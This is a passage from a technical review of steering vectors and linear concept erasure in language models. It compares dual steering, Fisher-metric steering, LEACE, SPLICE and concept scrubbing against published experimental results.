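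Euclidean steering adds a multiple of the probe w to the representation x. *Dual steering* instead adds a multiple of w to φ, then looks for the representation that has the new φ. In the example, φ moves along (1, 0) until its first entry is zero, which takes it to (0, 0.3) and leaves "friend" at 0.3.

The paper's main theorem is that this edit has the smallest KL(old‖new) among all edits that give the probe the same score. The proof uses the gradient of the divergence with respect to the new representation x', which is φ(x') − φ(x). At the smallest divergence on the hyperplane of points with the required score, this gradient must be perpendicular to the hyperplane, so it is a multiple of w.

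The theorem has a second part, about off-target effects. It assumes that the concept divides some of the vocabulary into pairs, such as "father" and "mother", and that the other tokens are neutral. It also assumes that the odds within every pair are the same. If "father" is six times as likely as "mother", then "uncle" has to be six times as likely as "aunt". The divergence then splits into two parts:

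KL(old‖new) = m × KL(concept) + KL(off-target)

Here m is the pairs' total probability before the edit. The concept term compares the old and new split within pairs, and the off-target term compares everything else, counting each pair as one item. If the probe's score determines the split within pairs, the concept term is the same for every edit that reaches the target, so the edit with the smallest total divergence also has the smallest off-target term. In the three-token example, the concept term is 0.198 for both edits, and the off-target term is 0.014 for the Euclidean edit and zero for dual steering.

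Real predictions don't satisfy these assumptions exactly. A context can make "father" much more likely than "mother" while favoring neither "uncle" nor "aunt". Wang and colleagues add that the odds can be equal across pairs at one representation and unequal at another. The second assumption, that the score determines the split, also fails. Park and colleagues found that steered representations usually gave the target words a lower share of the pairs' probability than natural representations with the same score. Without these assumptions, dual steering still has the smallest total divergence for a given score, but the proof no longer covers the off-target part.

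### Following the path in small steps

One can't always solve for the representation directly. Since φ is a weighted average of unembedding vectors, it can't leave the region that they enclose, and moving it along w may run into the boundary. The algorithm therefore moves in small steps:

1. Compute Cov_p(γ) at the current representation, using the 20,000 most likely tokens.
2. Add a small multiple of the identity matrix (0.005 in the experiments).
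3. Solve for the vector v that this matrix maps to w.
4. Move the representation a fixed distance along v, and repeat.

The second step is necessary because the model's predictions are often concentrated on a few tokens. If only "father" and "uncle" have any probability, the covariance matrix contains no variance in gender, and no v solves the equation. Adding the identity ensures that a solution exists. The first steps then spread probability over more tokens, until the feminine words have enough of it for the covariance matrix to include variance in gender. But the identity is also the Euclidean metric, so the algorithm behaves much like Euclidean steering where the prediction is so concentrated that the covariance is almost zero.

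### Tests on text and images

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B with three changes of verb form (such as "maintain" to "maintains") and a change from English to French. They took contexts from web text and kept those where the three most likely next tokens all belonged to the concept's pairs and had a total probability of at least 0.7. For each concept, they steered until the target words had almost all of the pairs' probability. During steering, they measured the total probability of the pairs, the off-target KL divergence, and changes in the ranking of off-target items.

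One context was "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Euclidean steering ended with the same shift, but on the way it gave a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to".

They also tested MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images. Given a caption, it assigns probabilities to a set of images, as a language model does to tokens. When they steered the caption "a photo of one cat" towards dogs, Euclidean steering made a picture of a cat with a dog the most likely image for part of the way. Dual steering moved the probability from cat pictures to the matching dog pictures, for example from a cat with a bicycle to a dog with a bicycle.

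Dual steering generally preserved the off-target distribution better in both models, but the size of its advantage depended on the vector. The main comparison uses the difference between the two classes' average φ. This vector is a probe, but Euclidean steering adds it to the representation as if it were an edit. With the ordinary difference in means d, Euclidean steering often did well. For several concepts it kept the total probability of the pairs roughly constant and the off-target divergence low, although it still changed the ranking of off-target items more than dual steering did.

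This result affects the choice of baseline, because many practitioners already add d. If the Euclidean method adds a probe instead, the comparison mixes the effect of the metric with the effect of using a probe as an edit.

### Adding a vector is optimal for the reversed divergence

Adding a vector at the last layer is also a smallest edit, if one measures KL(new‖old) and changes the condition. Let δ be the vector, and require the average of δ·γ under the new prediction to have some value c. Let p be the old prediction, and let p_t be the prediction after adding tδ to the representation, with t chosen so that p_t meets the condition. For any prediction q that also meets it,

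KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_t) + tc − log E_p[e^(tδ·γ)]

The last two terms are the same for every such q, and the first is zero only if q equals p_t. So no other q that meets the condition has a smaller KL(new‖old), even if it comes from an edit at another layer.

In the three-token example with δ = (1, 0), requiring the average of δ·γ to be zero means that "father" and "mother" are equally likely, the same target as before. By this measure the Euclidean edit is better than dual steering, with a divergence of 0.236 against 0.250. Fixing this average generally differs from fixing a probe score, because the average is taken over the predicted tokens, while a probe score is computed from the representation.

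The formula that splits the divergence also explains why "friend" gains probability. In KL(new‖old), the concept term is multiplied by the total probability of the pairs after the edit instead of before it. An edit can therefore reduce the divergence by moving probability away from the pairs. In the example, reducing their total from 0.70 to 0.62 lowers the concept term by 0.028 and raises the off-target term by 0.015. Park and colleagues attribute the success of Euclidean steering along d to cases where the total stays about constant, so the divergence isn't reduced in this way.

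A similar difference appears when moving between contexts. Halfway along the straight line between a representation that predicts "Paris" and one that predicts "Berlin", both words become less likely, and words that suit both contexts, such as "the", become more likely. The prediction halfway along the dual path is the average of the two original predictions. Between "a black dog" and "a white dog", the straight path favors a picture of a black-and-white dog.

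Whether to use KL(old‖new) or KL(new‖old) depends on which errors matter more. KL(old‖new) is large when an edit makes likely tokens unlikely, and KL(new‖old) is large when it makes unlikely tokens likely. Park and colleagues minimize KL(old‖new). Entesari and colleagues penalize an approximation to KL(new‖old), which developers also usually use to keep a fine-tuned model close to the original. So two methods that both minimize "the change in predictions" can result in different edits.

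### Fisher, Euclidean and exact KL penalties compared

Entesari and colleagues search for a separate vector for each position in a response to raise the score that a reward model gives the response, instead of fixing a probe score. They subtract a penalty based on the Fisher metric to keep the vectors from changing the predictions too much. In one experiment, with 100 prompts and a model of 1.2 billion parameters, they also tried other penalties. The table shows the reward of the best response found, the length of the steering vectors, and the KL divergence summed over the positions of texts written by the unsteered model.

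| Penalty | Reward | Length of vectors | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher metric | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| KL divergence itself | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Euclidean length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| None | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |

The Fisher penalty gave the highest reward, with less than a third of the divergence of unpenalized steering. The Euclidean penalty's lower reward doesn't show that the Euclidean metric is worse, because the penalty kept the vectors so short that the model hardly changed. Picking the best of 256 unsteered responses gave a higher reward (8.89) than steering with the Euclidean penalty. A fair comparison would adjust the strength of each penalty until the divergences matched.

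Surprisingly, penalizing the KL divergence directly did worse than penalizing an approximation to it. The paper doesn't identify the cause, but it says the method uses the approximation because estimates of the exact gradient from sampled text can be very noisy.

### Carrying the metric back to earlier layers

Most steering happens at earlier layers, where the remaining layers transform an edit before it affects the prediction. A small edit v at such a layer changes the last representation by about Jv. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, records how fast each number in the last representation changes with each number in the earlier one. Write H for the Fisher metric at the last layer. The divergence is then approximately

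KL(old‖new) ≈ ½ (Jv)'H(Jv) = ½ v'Gv, with G = J'HJ

Wang and colleagues call G the pullback Fisher metric and their method for steering with it FishBack. A probe w on the last representation becomes J'w at the earlier layer, and the formula for the nearest edit applies with G as the metric. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, G assigns size zero to any direction that has no effect on later layers.

The exact G for GPT-2 Small is very far from Euclidean. The best multiple of the identity differs from it by more than 97% at every layer. The effective number of directions that matter for the prediction is about 18 out of 768 at layer 3 and about 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B it is 3 to 6 out of 4,096, but this estimate uses only the 50 strongest directions.

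Calculating G in full for a model with 8 billion parameters would take too much memory and time. For models of this size, FishBack finds the 50 strongest directions of G by multiplying G by random vectors, keeps only the 1,000 most likely tokens, and computes J once at the start instead of at every step.

FishBack doesn't apply exactly the edit in the theorem. That edit can be nearly perpendicular to the probe J'w, so reaching the target can take impractically large steps. Wang and colleagues therefore fix the cosine between the edit and the probe at 0.3 for GPT-2 Small and 0.5 for the larger models, and use G only to choose the rest of the direction. In the larger models, the cosine before this adjustment was typically between 0.68 and 0.87, so the applied edit is usually at a wider angle to the probe than the metric calls for.

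### Swapping only the metric

The experiments use three concepts, which change verbs such as "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". In each context, each method steers until the changed forms have 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the probability that the model assigns to the verb pairs. The experiments compare the methods' off-target divergences at each percentage and include only cases where both methods reach it.

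To isolate the effect of the metric, Wang and colleagues ran the same procedure with G replaced by the identity, so that the edit moves along the probe. They also compared FishBack with five existing methods. The table gives the median ratio of each method's off-target divergence to FishBack's, with the range of the middle half of cases in brackets. It covers all four layers tested in GPT-2 Small and the early and middle layers of the larger models.

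| Compared with FishBack | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same procedure, Euclidean metric | 1.30 (1.03–1.82) | 1.79 (0.90–5.13) | 2.45 (1.38–4.84) |
| Difference in means (CAA) | 1.42 (0.81–3.03) | 2.22 (0.88–5.66) | 1.77 (0.94–5.19) |
| Difference between two prompts (ActAdd) | 6.52 (2.32–30.89) | 3.50 (1.63–10.98) | 2.93 (1.38–8.47) |
| Directions from attention-head probes (ITI) | 2.01 (1.11–5.59) | 3.08 (1.05–7.91) | 3.61 (1.37–9.44) |
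| Trained low-rank edit (ReFT) | 2.67 (1.36–8.52) | 2.20 (0.89–5.60) | 1.93 (0.94–5.87) |
| Singh and colleagues' method | 1.97 (1.16–4.99) | 2.75 (1.06–7.07) | 2.11 (1.00–5.72) |

Changing only the metric from the Euclidean one reduced the off-target divergence in 80% of the GPT-2 Small cases, 70% of the Llama cases and 87% of the Qwen cases. The size of the effect varied widely. In Llama-3-8B, the Euclidean version had lower divergence in about 30% of cases, but more than five times as much in another quarter. The difference in means was again one of the stronger baselines.

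If we pick the best of the five existing methods for each case, FishBack's advantage shrinks to 1.25, 1.64 and 1.49. In practice, this choice requires running all five methods, but the smaller advantage suggests that the best direction varies between contexts more than any one method accounts for.

### Where the advantage disappears

In the two larger models, the metric made no reliable difference at the deepest layers tested, about three quarters of the way through the network. One of 18 statistical tests was significant there in Llama-3-8B and two of 18 in Qwen3-8B, compared with 15 of 17 and 15 of 18 at the earliest layers. These counts include the comparisons with existing methods.

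Wang and colleagues explain this by the shape of G, which is less uneven at deeper layers. The condition number of G, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, limits the possible gain over Euclidean steering. It falls from about 12,000 at layer 8 of Llama-3-8B to 3,900 at layer 24. But it is already 4,000 at layer 16, where 10 of 18 tests were significant. Even a condition number of 3,900 allows a cost ratio of nearly 1,000, far above any median in the table. So the condition number can't explain why the gain disappears between layers 16 and 24.

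Their other explanation fits the results better. A metric changes the best edit only if the probe is spread over directions that G weights differently. At the deepest layers of the larger models, the gain in individual cases correlated with a measure of how the probe lines up with the metric (0.50 in Llama-3-8B and 0.62 in Qwen3-8B), while at the earliest layers the correlation was close to zero. In GPT-2 Small, the advantage persisted at every layer, and the correlation at the deepest layer was negative. The researchers call this unexplained.

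They also tested using the last layer's metric H at an earlier layer, without J. The off-target divergence was 1.35 to 2.72 times FishBack's in GPT-2 Small and 1.41 to 3.56 times in Qwen3-8B. Too few Llama-3-8B cases reached the targets for a firm result. At the early and middle layers of the two larger models, the edit from H was almost parallel to the probe. So the dual steering direction doesn't carry over to an earlier layer unless one also accounts for the layers in between.

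### What the FishBack tests leave out

The off-target measure in these experiments ignores much of what an edit can do. It rescales the probabilities of the tokens outside the verb pairs to add up to 1, then compares this distribution before and after the edit. In the three-token example, "friend" is the only such token, so its rescaled probability is always 1 and every edit gets a perfect score, even though the Euclidean edit raised "friend" from 0.30 to 0.38. The measure also can't detect probability shifting from one verb to another.

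Wang and colleagues justify the measure by saying that the verb pairs have a small share of the probability in their contexts. But they selected contexts where the three most likely tokens all belong to the pairs and together have at least 70% of the probability. The reported divergence therefore covers at most 30% of the original prediction.

Counting only the cases where both methods reach the target matters most for Qwen3-8B. The Euclidean version reached 23–36% of the targets in that model and FishBack reached 68–75%, so the ratio of 2.45 comes from only 165 cases. It's unclear how the excluded cases would have changed the ratio, but they suggest that FishBack's metric helped it reach more targets. At the last layer tested in GPT-2 Small, the Euclidean version reached more targets than FishBack, 100% against 91%.

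Finally, G only measures the prediction of the next token. Attention at later positions also reads from a representation edited at an early layer, so an edit with size zero under G can still change the rest of the text. Three verb forms are also a narrow test, because a single token expresses each of them, unlike concepts such as politeness.

### Predicting the gain in advance

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tests the same metric more widely, on 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, including some that aren't transformers. For small edits, the approximation ½v'Gv was accurate. Across 99 combinations of model, layer and prompt, the measured divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted value, with a median of 1.00.

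The metric also predicts how much larger the Euclidean edit's divergence will be than the Fisher edit's. If q is the probe at the chosen layer, moving along a direction u produces a divergence proportional to u'Gu/(q·u)² for each unit of squared change in the score. Dividing this quantity for the Euclidean direction by its value for the Fisher direction gives the expected ratio of their divergences before one makes any edit. In 3,515 comparisons, the measured ratio was typically 97% of the predicted ratio. It fell further below the prediction as the edits grew, averaging 92%, 86% and 76% of it at three increasing sizes. As with FishBack, the Fisher edit's advantage was largest at early and middle layers and shrank towards the output.

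When Picozzi recomputed both directions after every step, the Euclidean path accumulated 11 to 127 times as much divergence as the Fisher path. These ratios are much larger than FishBack's, perhaps partly because FishBack fixes the cosine between the edit and the probe, which limits how much the metric can change the edit's direction. The measures also differ, since Picozzi's path totals include the intended change and FishBack's off-target measure excludes it. In these comparisons the Euclidean edit again moves along the probe, so they don't show how much the Fisher edit would improve on the difference in means.

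Picozzi also examined the multiple of the identity that all these methods add to make the metric invertible. G measures the same change in any coordinates, but adding the identity makes the edit depend on the coordinates of the representation. The edit stays the same only if one also converts the added matrix when changing coordinates. Dual steering and FishBack both add the identity in the model's own coordinates, so they keep some of the arbitrariness of Euclidean distance.

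Recomputing the metric for every prompt takes a lot of computation, so Picozzi also tried a fixed metric, the average of G over four reference prompts. He used it to build one steering vector from four other prompts, then added this vector to eight new prompts. In all 24 settings, across four models, the vector shifted the predictions on the new prompts in the intended direction on average. For the same effect on the prompts it was built from, it changed the predictions on the reference texts 3 to 6 times less than a Euclidean vector did.

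Averaging the metric works here because the edit v is the same for every prompt, so the average of v'G(x)v over the prompts equals v'Ḡv, where Ḡ is the average metric. This isn't true when the edit changes with the representation, as it does in erasure.

### Erasure when the metric varies

The eraser from *LEACE* makes the smallest edit under every fixed metric, but the Fisher metric varies between representations. In the three-token example, the variance of the first entry is 0.45 at the starting point. If the model were more confident, with probability 0.98 for "father" and 0.01 for each of the other tokens, the variance would be 0.049. The same small change would then have about a ninth of the squared length under the Fisher metric.

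The four-point example shows that the result can fail. Suppose changes to the points (1, 2) and (−1, −2) count three times as much as changes to the other two. An edit erases the class only if its output doesn't depend on the original second number, so the new second number has to be a multiple of the first. LEACE uses a multiple of 1, but with these weights a multiple of 1.5 gives the smallest total change.

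| Original | Weight | After LEACE | After the best edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 1.5) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1.5) |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1.5) |
| (−1, −2) | 3 | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1.5) |

Both edits make the classes indistinguishable. The average weighted squared change is 2 for LEACE and 1.5 for the best edit, which moves the high-weight points by 0.5 and the low-weight points by 1.5.

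Replacing the varying metric with its average would rank the two edits in the wrong order. The average weight is 2, and using it for every point gives LEACE a size of 2 and the other edit a size of 2.5. Averaging discards the fact that the other edit makes its large changes at points where the weight is small.

This example is easy to fix because only the overall size of the metric varies. The argument that separates the rows of P still works if the metric at x is a fixed matrix M multiplied by a weight that depends on x. The best edit is then given by the LEACE formula with a weighted mean and covariance of the data, and M still makes no difference. The Fisher metric isn't of this form, since the relative weight it gives to different directions also depends on x. The rows of P therefore no longer separate, and the best edit may move representations in directions other than d. In principle,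 one could still find this edit by solving a system of linear equations, with almost 17 million unknowns for Llama-3-8B.

The same problem affects steering with the difference in means, d. If the metric varies, an edit can do better than adding d to every representation by moving some by more than d and others by less, as long as the average change is still d.

Even the best edit under the Fisher metric might not be the one that changes the predictions least. It would make its largest changes where the model is most confident, because the metric is smallest there, but the approximation is also least reliable for large changes there. In the example with probabilities 0.999 and 0.001, the approximation underestimated the divergence by a factor of almost 29. An eraser designed to preserve predictions would have to use the exact divergence, and the LEACE proof doesn't apply to that.

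## What an optimality guarantee says about model behaviour

A proof that an edit is the smallest of its kind is about vectors, but the people who use the edit care about what the model then does. Belrose and colleagues call LEACE "surgical" because it changes representations less than other erasers do. They describe it as closer to an ideal edit that removes one concept and leaves everything else alone. This inference needs three premises:

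1. The condition that the edit satisfies captures the concept.
2. The distance that the edit minimises tracks the damage to everything else.
3. An average over the fitting data at one layer carries over to the running model.

The proof of minimality establishes none of these, so each needs its own evidence.

### Equal averages and the concept itself

LEACE gives both classes the same average representation, but smaller groups within them can still differ. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men, all nurses or surgeons. Nurses make up 80% of the women and 20% of the men. The first number of each representation is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, and the second is 1 for women and 0 for men. The difference in means between women and men is (0.6, 1), and the best probe for gender uses only the second number. LEACE therefore sets the second number to 0.5 for everyone, lowers the first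 by 0.3 for women and raises it by 0.3 for men, so the first number becomes 0.7 for female nurses and 1.3 for male nurses.

| Person | Original | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0.7, 0.5) |
| Male nurse | (1, 0) | (1.3, 0.5) |
| Female surgeon | (0, 1) | (−0.3, 0.5) |
| Male surgeon | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.5) |

After the edit, women and men both average 0.5 on the first number, so no linear classifier can predict gender better than a constant guess. But male nurses now score 0.6 higher than female nurses, although the two groups scored the same before. A later step in the model that treats everyone with a score of at least 1 as a nurse would recognise all the nurses before the edit but only the male nurses afterwards. The exact values also reveal each person's gender.

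Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, so that no linear classifier could predict gender from them. The gap between women and men in how often a classifier identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and overall accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier on the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, so the classifier's errors still depended on gender.

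For some concepts, it is unclear what erasure should produce. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods that explain a model's decisions through concepts, applies LEACE only to disease symptoms, because a patient can lack a symptom. It excludes concepts such as gender and occupation because they have no absent state, which makes erasing them "ill-defined". LEACE's proof needs only labelled classes, not an absent state, but it doesn't establish what the result means when it is a value that nobody has, such as the gender of 0.5 in the example above.

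Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, found that deleting a concept was less thorough than replacing its value. They gave BERT sentences with a missing verb, such as "the boy with the keys … the door", and edited its representation of whether the subject is singular or plural. To check the edits, they trained two separate neural networks on other sentences. One predicted whether the subject is singular or plural, and the other predicted the same for the noun just before the verb ("keys"), which the edit should leave alone.

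At the last layer, the older erasure method INLP scored 0.33 out of 1 for completeness, so the first network still gave one of the two options about 83% of the probability on average. AlterRep, which uses INLP's classifiers to push the representation to the opposite value, scored 1.00. The two methods scored similarly for leaving the other noun alone, with 0.78 for INLP and 0.72 for AlterRep. Canby and colleagues think the problem is more with the idea of erasure than with any particular method. Every English noun is singular or plural, so the networks had never processed a representation of a noun that was neither. They didn't test LEACE.

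Nonlinear methods may also still be able to detect a concept. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the representation is intractable, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

Steering can fail for a similar reason. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes layers where a small neural network can extract an answer from the representation but a linear readout can't. Adding the difference in means at these layers meets the edit's condition, since it matches the class means by construction, but it doesn't make the model give that answer.

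When the condition on an edit is a target probe score, how well it captures the intended concept depends on the probe. The guarantee that Park and colleagues prove for dual steering assumes that a score means the same thing after the edit, but this assumption can fail. If the polite texts in the probe's training data are also the long ones, the probe can use length as evidence of politeness. Its scores will still be mostly accurate on similar texts, but an edit can reach the target score partly by changing the model's representation of length.

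### Concept scrubbing

To test how much language models rely on parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*. An edit at one layer changes the input to all later layers, so they fitted the edits in order, each on representations already changed by the earlier edits. They used the LLaMA and Pythia models of 2023 and measured how well each model predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. One baseline predicted each token from its overall frequency alone.

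| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
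| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on parts of speech, and that SAL does more collateral damage than LEACE. They point out that they would have overestimated the importance of parts of speech if they had used only SAL. LEACE could also lead to an overestimate. Its edit raises LLaMA-7B's loss by 1.04 bits, and the experiment can't show how much of that comes from losing the concept and how much from other damage.

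Some of the damage must come from the frozen layers processing the edited representations badly, not just from lost information. A predictor that only lacked information about parts of speech could fall back on token frequencies, so it should never do worse than that baseline. Yet LEACE leaves three of the four Pythia models worse than the baseline, and SAL does so in all seven models.

The edit also has to change every other linear score whose average differs between the classes. Nouns and verbs probably differ in average frequency, length and position in the sentence. If the model relies on word frequency, scrubbing part of speech would hurt its performance even if it never used part of speech itself.

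The comparison with SAL is flawed too. The version of SAL in this experiment has no constant term b, so it can also shift the overall mean, which LEACE keeps fixed. The 1.51-bit difference between the two methods in LLaMA-7B may therefore come partly from the missing constant and partly from the choice of projection.

### What the random control settles

As a control, Belrose and colleagues deleted as many random directions as the real edit deletes. The loss hardly changed, so deleting a few arbitrary directions does little harm in itself. But the control doesn't match the size of the real edit's change. Suppose the edit deletes 17 directions, as it does for the 18 categories in BERT. Deleting 17 random directions in LLaMA-7B removes on average 17/4,096, or about 0.4%, of a representation's squared length, while deleting concept directions can remove much more.

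In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) used mean projection to erase syntactic relations (such as subject or object) from BERT's representations. The average cosine similarity between the original and edited representations was 0.81, compared with 0.97 when they deleted the same number of random directions as a control. Both edits are orthogonal projections, so mean projection removed about 34% of the squared length and the control about 6%. A better control would delete random directions until the change was as large as the one from mean projection.

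### Repeating the test with smaller edits

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated *amnesic probing*, a 2021 method that erases a property and checks whether the model gets worse at predicting words. They compared INLP, which the original study used, with mean projection and LEACE. The table shows BERT's accuracy when the word it has to predict is visible in the input. The random rows show its accuracy after deleting as many random directions as the methods named in brackets delete.

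| Edit | Syntactic relations (41 classes) | Fine parts of speech (45) | Coarse parts of speech (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random (INLP) | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random (mean projection, LEACE) | about 94% | about 94% | about 94% |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less harm than deleting equally many random directions, so those results are not evidence about either property. Mean projection and LEACE both pass this test, though the size of the control is a problem here too.

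A further test gives the model the correct labels after the edit. The labels should restore accuracy if it dropped because the property was lost, but not if the edit destroyed other information. Accuracy with the labels was about 97% for mean projection and LEACE on all three properties, and 87–97% for INLP. This shows that the smaller edits preserved the other information needed to predict the word. It doesn't show that the original network can use that information, because the test uses a different output layer. With that layer, accuracy after erasure was at most 6% without the labels, and the 97% with them is higher than the unedited model's 94.1% in the main test.

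The best evidence that smaller edits do less damage comes from comparing LEACE with mean projection, since both delete the directions that separate the class means. LEACE lowered accuracy less for all three properties, and the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.34, 1.06 and 0.19 with LEACE and 0.89, 1.63 and 0.49 with mean projection. The same held when the word was hidden. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, who report a single run, nevertheless call the two methods highly comparable and recommend trying mean projection first because it takes less compute.

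This evidence doesn't show which distance matters, though, because LEACE makes the smaller edit under every fixed metric.

### Preserving a chosen task

A developer who knows what the edit should preserve can make that part of the condition. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, require that PΣ_xz = 0, as in LEACE, and also that

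PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

Here Σ_xz and Σ_xy are the covariances of the representation with the concept z and with the label y of a task to preserve, such as profession. The resulting edit, SPLICE, exists if the column spaces of the two covariances share no direction after whitening. The new condition also applies to each row of P separately, so SPLICE is again the smallest edit under every fixed metric.

In the example of nurses and surgeons, SPLICE gives the first number the following values:

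- 0.81 for female nurses
- 1.75 for male nurses
- −0.75 for female surgeons
- 0.19 for male surgeons

LEACE reduces the covariance of this number with profession from 0.25 to 0.16. SPLICE restores it by multiplying everyone's distance from the average after LEACE by 0.25/0.16, or about 1.56. This increases the difference between a nurse and a surgeon of the same gender from 1 to 1.56, and the difference between male and female nurses from 0.6 to 0.94. When the task and the concept are correlated, the edit has to exaggerate what remains of the task to preserve the covariance, so it doesn't preserve the representation.

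This may explain a surprising result with Llama models. Holstege and colleagues wanted the models to choose between "he" and "she" based on facts (as for "waitress") and not on stereotypes (as for "nurse"). They edited the last layer and tested the models on professions they hadn't used for fitting, choosing prompts so that the factual and stereotype scores were uncorrelated. For each score, they estimated the factor by which a one-unit increase multiplies the odds of "he" over "she". All three edits reduced the stereotype factor from 3.6–4.0 to 0.79–0.88, where 1 means no influence. The table shows the factual factor, which the edit should leave unchanged.

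| Model and layers edited | No edit | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, last layer | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B, last layer | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B, last layer | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |
| Llama 2 7B, last three layers | 15.71 | 4.07 | 14.30 | 37.94 |
| Llama 2 7B, last five layers | 15.71 | 5.29 | 14.35 | 15.09 |
| Llama 2 7B, last nine layers | 15.71 | 6.48 | 26.12 | 78.17 |

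Holstege and colleagues count a higher factor as better, but if the aim is to leave factual gender unchanged, SPLICE raises the factor too much in both Llama 2 models. At the last layer of Llama 2 7B, SPLICE multiplies the factor by 1.54 and LEACE divides it by 1.29, so LEACE stays closer to the original value. SPLICE is closer in Llama 3 8B. When applied to the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, SPLICE makes the factor five times as large as in the unedited model.

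On WinoBias, a test of which profession a pronoun refers to, SPLICE at the last layer improved accuracy more than the other edits in two of three Llama models. Accuracy fell as Holstege and colleagues applied SPLICE to more layers. They suggest this is because SPLICE has to preserve covariances with 40 professions at once. They report that SPLICE sometimes fails at middle layers, and hope to adapt it to preserve the directions the model uses there.

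### When the rest of the model can adapt

Holstege and colleagues also prove that the choice among erasers sometimes makes no difference to the final predictions. If two projections have the same kernel, new linear classifiers fitted without regularisation to their respective outputs make identical predictions. The theorem assumes that the loss has a unique minimum.

Projections with the same kernel make the same representations indistinguishable, so an invertible linear map turns the outputs of one into the outputs of the other. A new classifier can include this map in its weights. In the earlier four-point example, mean projection turns (1, 2) into (1, 0) and LEACE turns it into (1, 1). A classifier with weights (a, 0) on the mean-projection outputs gives each of the four points the same score as a classifier with weights (a/2, a/2) on the LEACE outputs.

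Regularisation breaks the equivalence because a penalty on the squared weights is twice as large for the first classifier (a²) as for the second (a²/2). Freezing the classifier also breaks it. A frozen classifier that uses only the second number scores every point 0 after mean projection, but 1 or −1 after LEACE.

Experiments with biographies from 28 professions are consistent with this. A frozen BERT classifier was 81.3% accurate without an edit, 78.4% after SAL and 81.1% after either LEACE or SPLICE. After refitting the last layer, accuracy was 81.5–81.6% for all three edits, even though the refitting used some regularisation.

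If a developer trains a new classifier on edited representations, the eraser that provably makes the smallest change guarantees nothing about the classifier's predictions that another eraser with the same kernel wouldn't. In a frozen language model, the eraser's range also matters. The smallest change comes from the range that keeps representations closest to the originals, but the later layers might work better with a different range.

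### From one layer to a running model

The guarantee that no linear classifier can detect a concept holds only at the edited layer. Suppose one number in the representation is always 0 for one class, and is −2 or 2 with equal probability for the other. Both classes have a mean of 0, so the number meets the condition for erasure. If the next layer replaces negative numbers with zero, the means become 0 and 1, and a linear classifier can detect the concept again. This is why concept scrubbing edits every layer.

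The same kind of edit can also affect behaviour very differently at different layers. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from BERT one layer at a time, predictions barely changed up to layer 8 and accuracy dropped most at layer 11, although linear probes predicted parts of speech best at earlier layers. Canby and colleagues found nonlinear edits most reliable in BERT's layers 1–9 and a linear edit most reliable in layers 10–12. A linear condition may therefore capture a concept well at one layer and poorly at another.

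Average accuracy over all words also understates losses concentrated in one kind of word. After Dobrzeniecka and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech information from BERT, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 88% to 21% with both mean projection and LEACE, while accuracy on verbs didn't change. The percentages for determiners are consistent with a sample of only 34 words, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a loss on determiners matters because function words carry much of a sentence's grammar.

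### Why steering affects each text differently

Adding the difference in means is, on average, the smallest edit that matches the class means, but the best change for an individual text may be different. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that steering will always have side effects, however well one estimates the vector. If a model represents more independent concepts than its representations have dimensions, some concept directions must overlap, and moving along one also changes the concepts whose directions overlap with it.

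This argument shows that the overlap isn't zero, but not that it is large. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a steering vector of length one would change the score of an unrelated concept by about that much. Across 100,000 such concepts, however, the squared changes would add up to about 24, compared with 1 for the intended concept.

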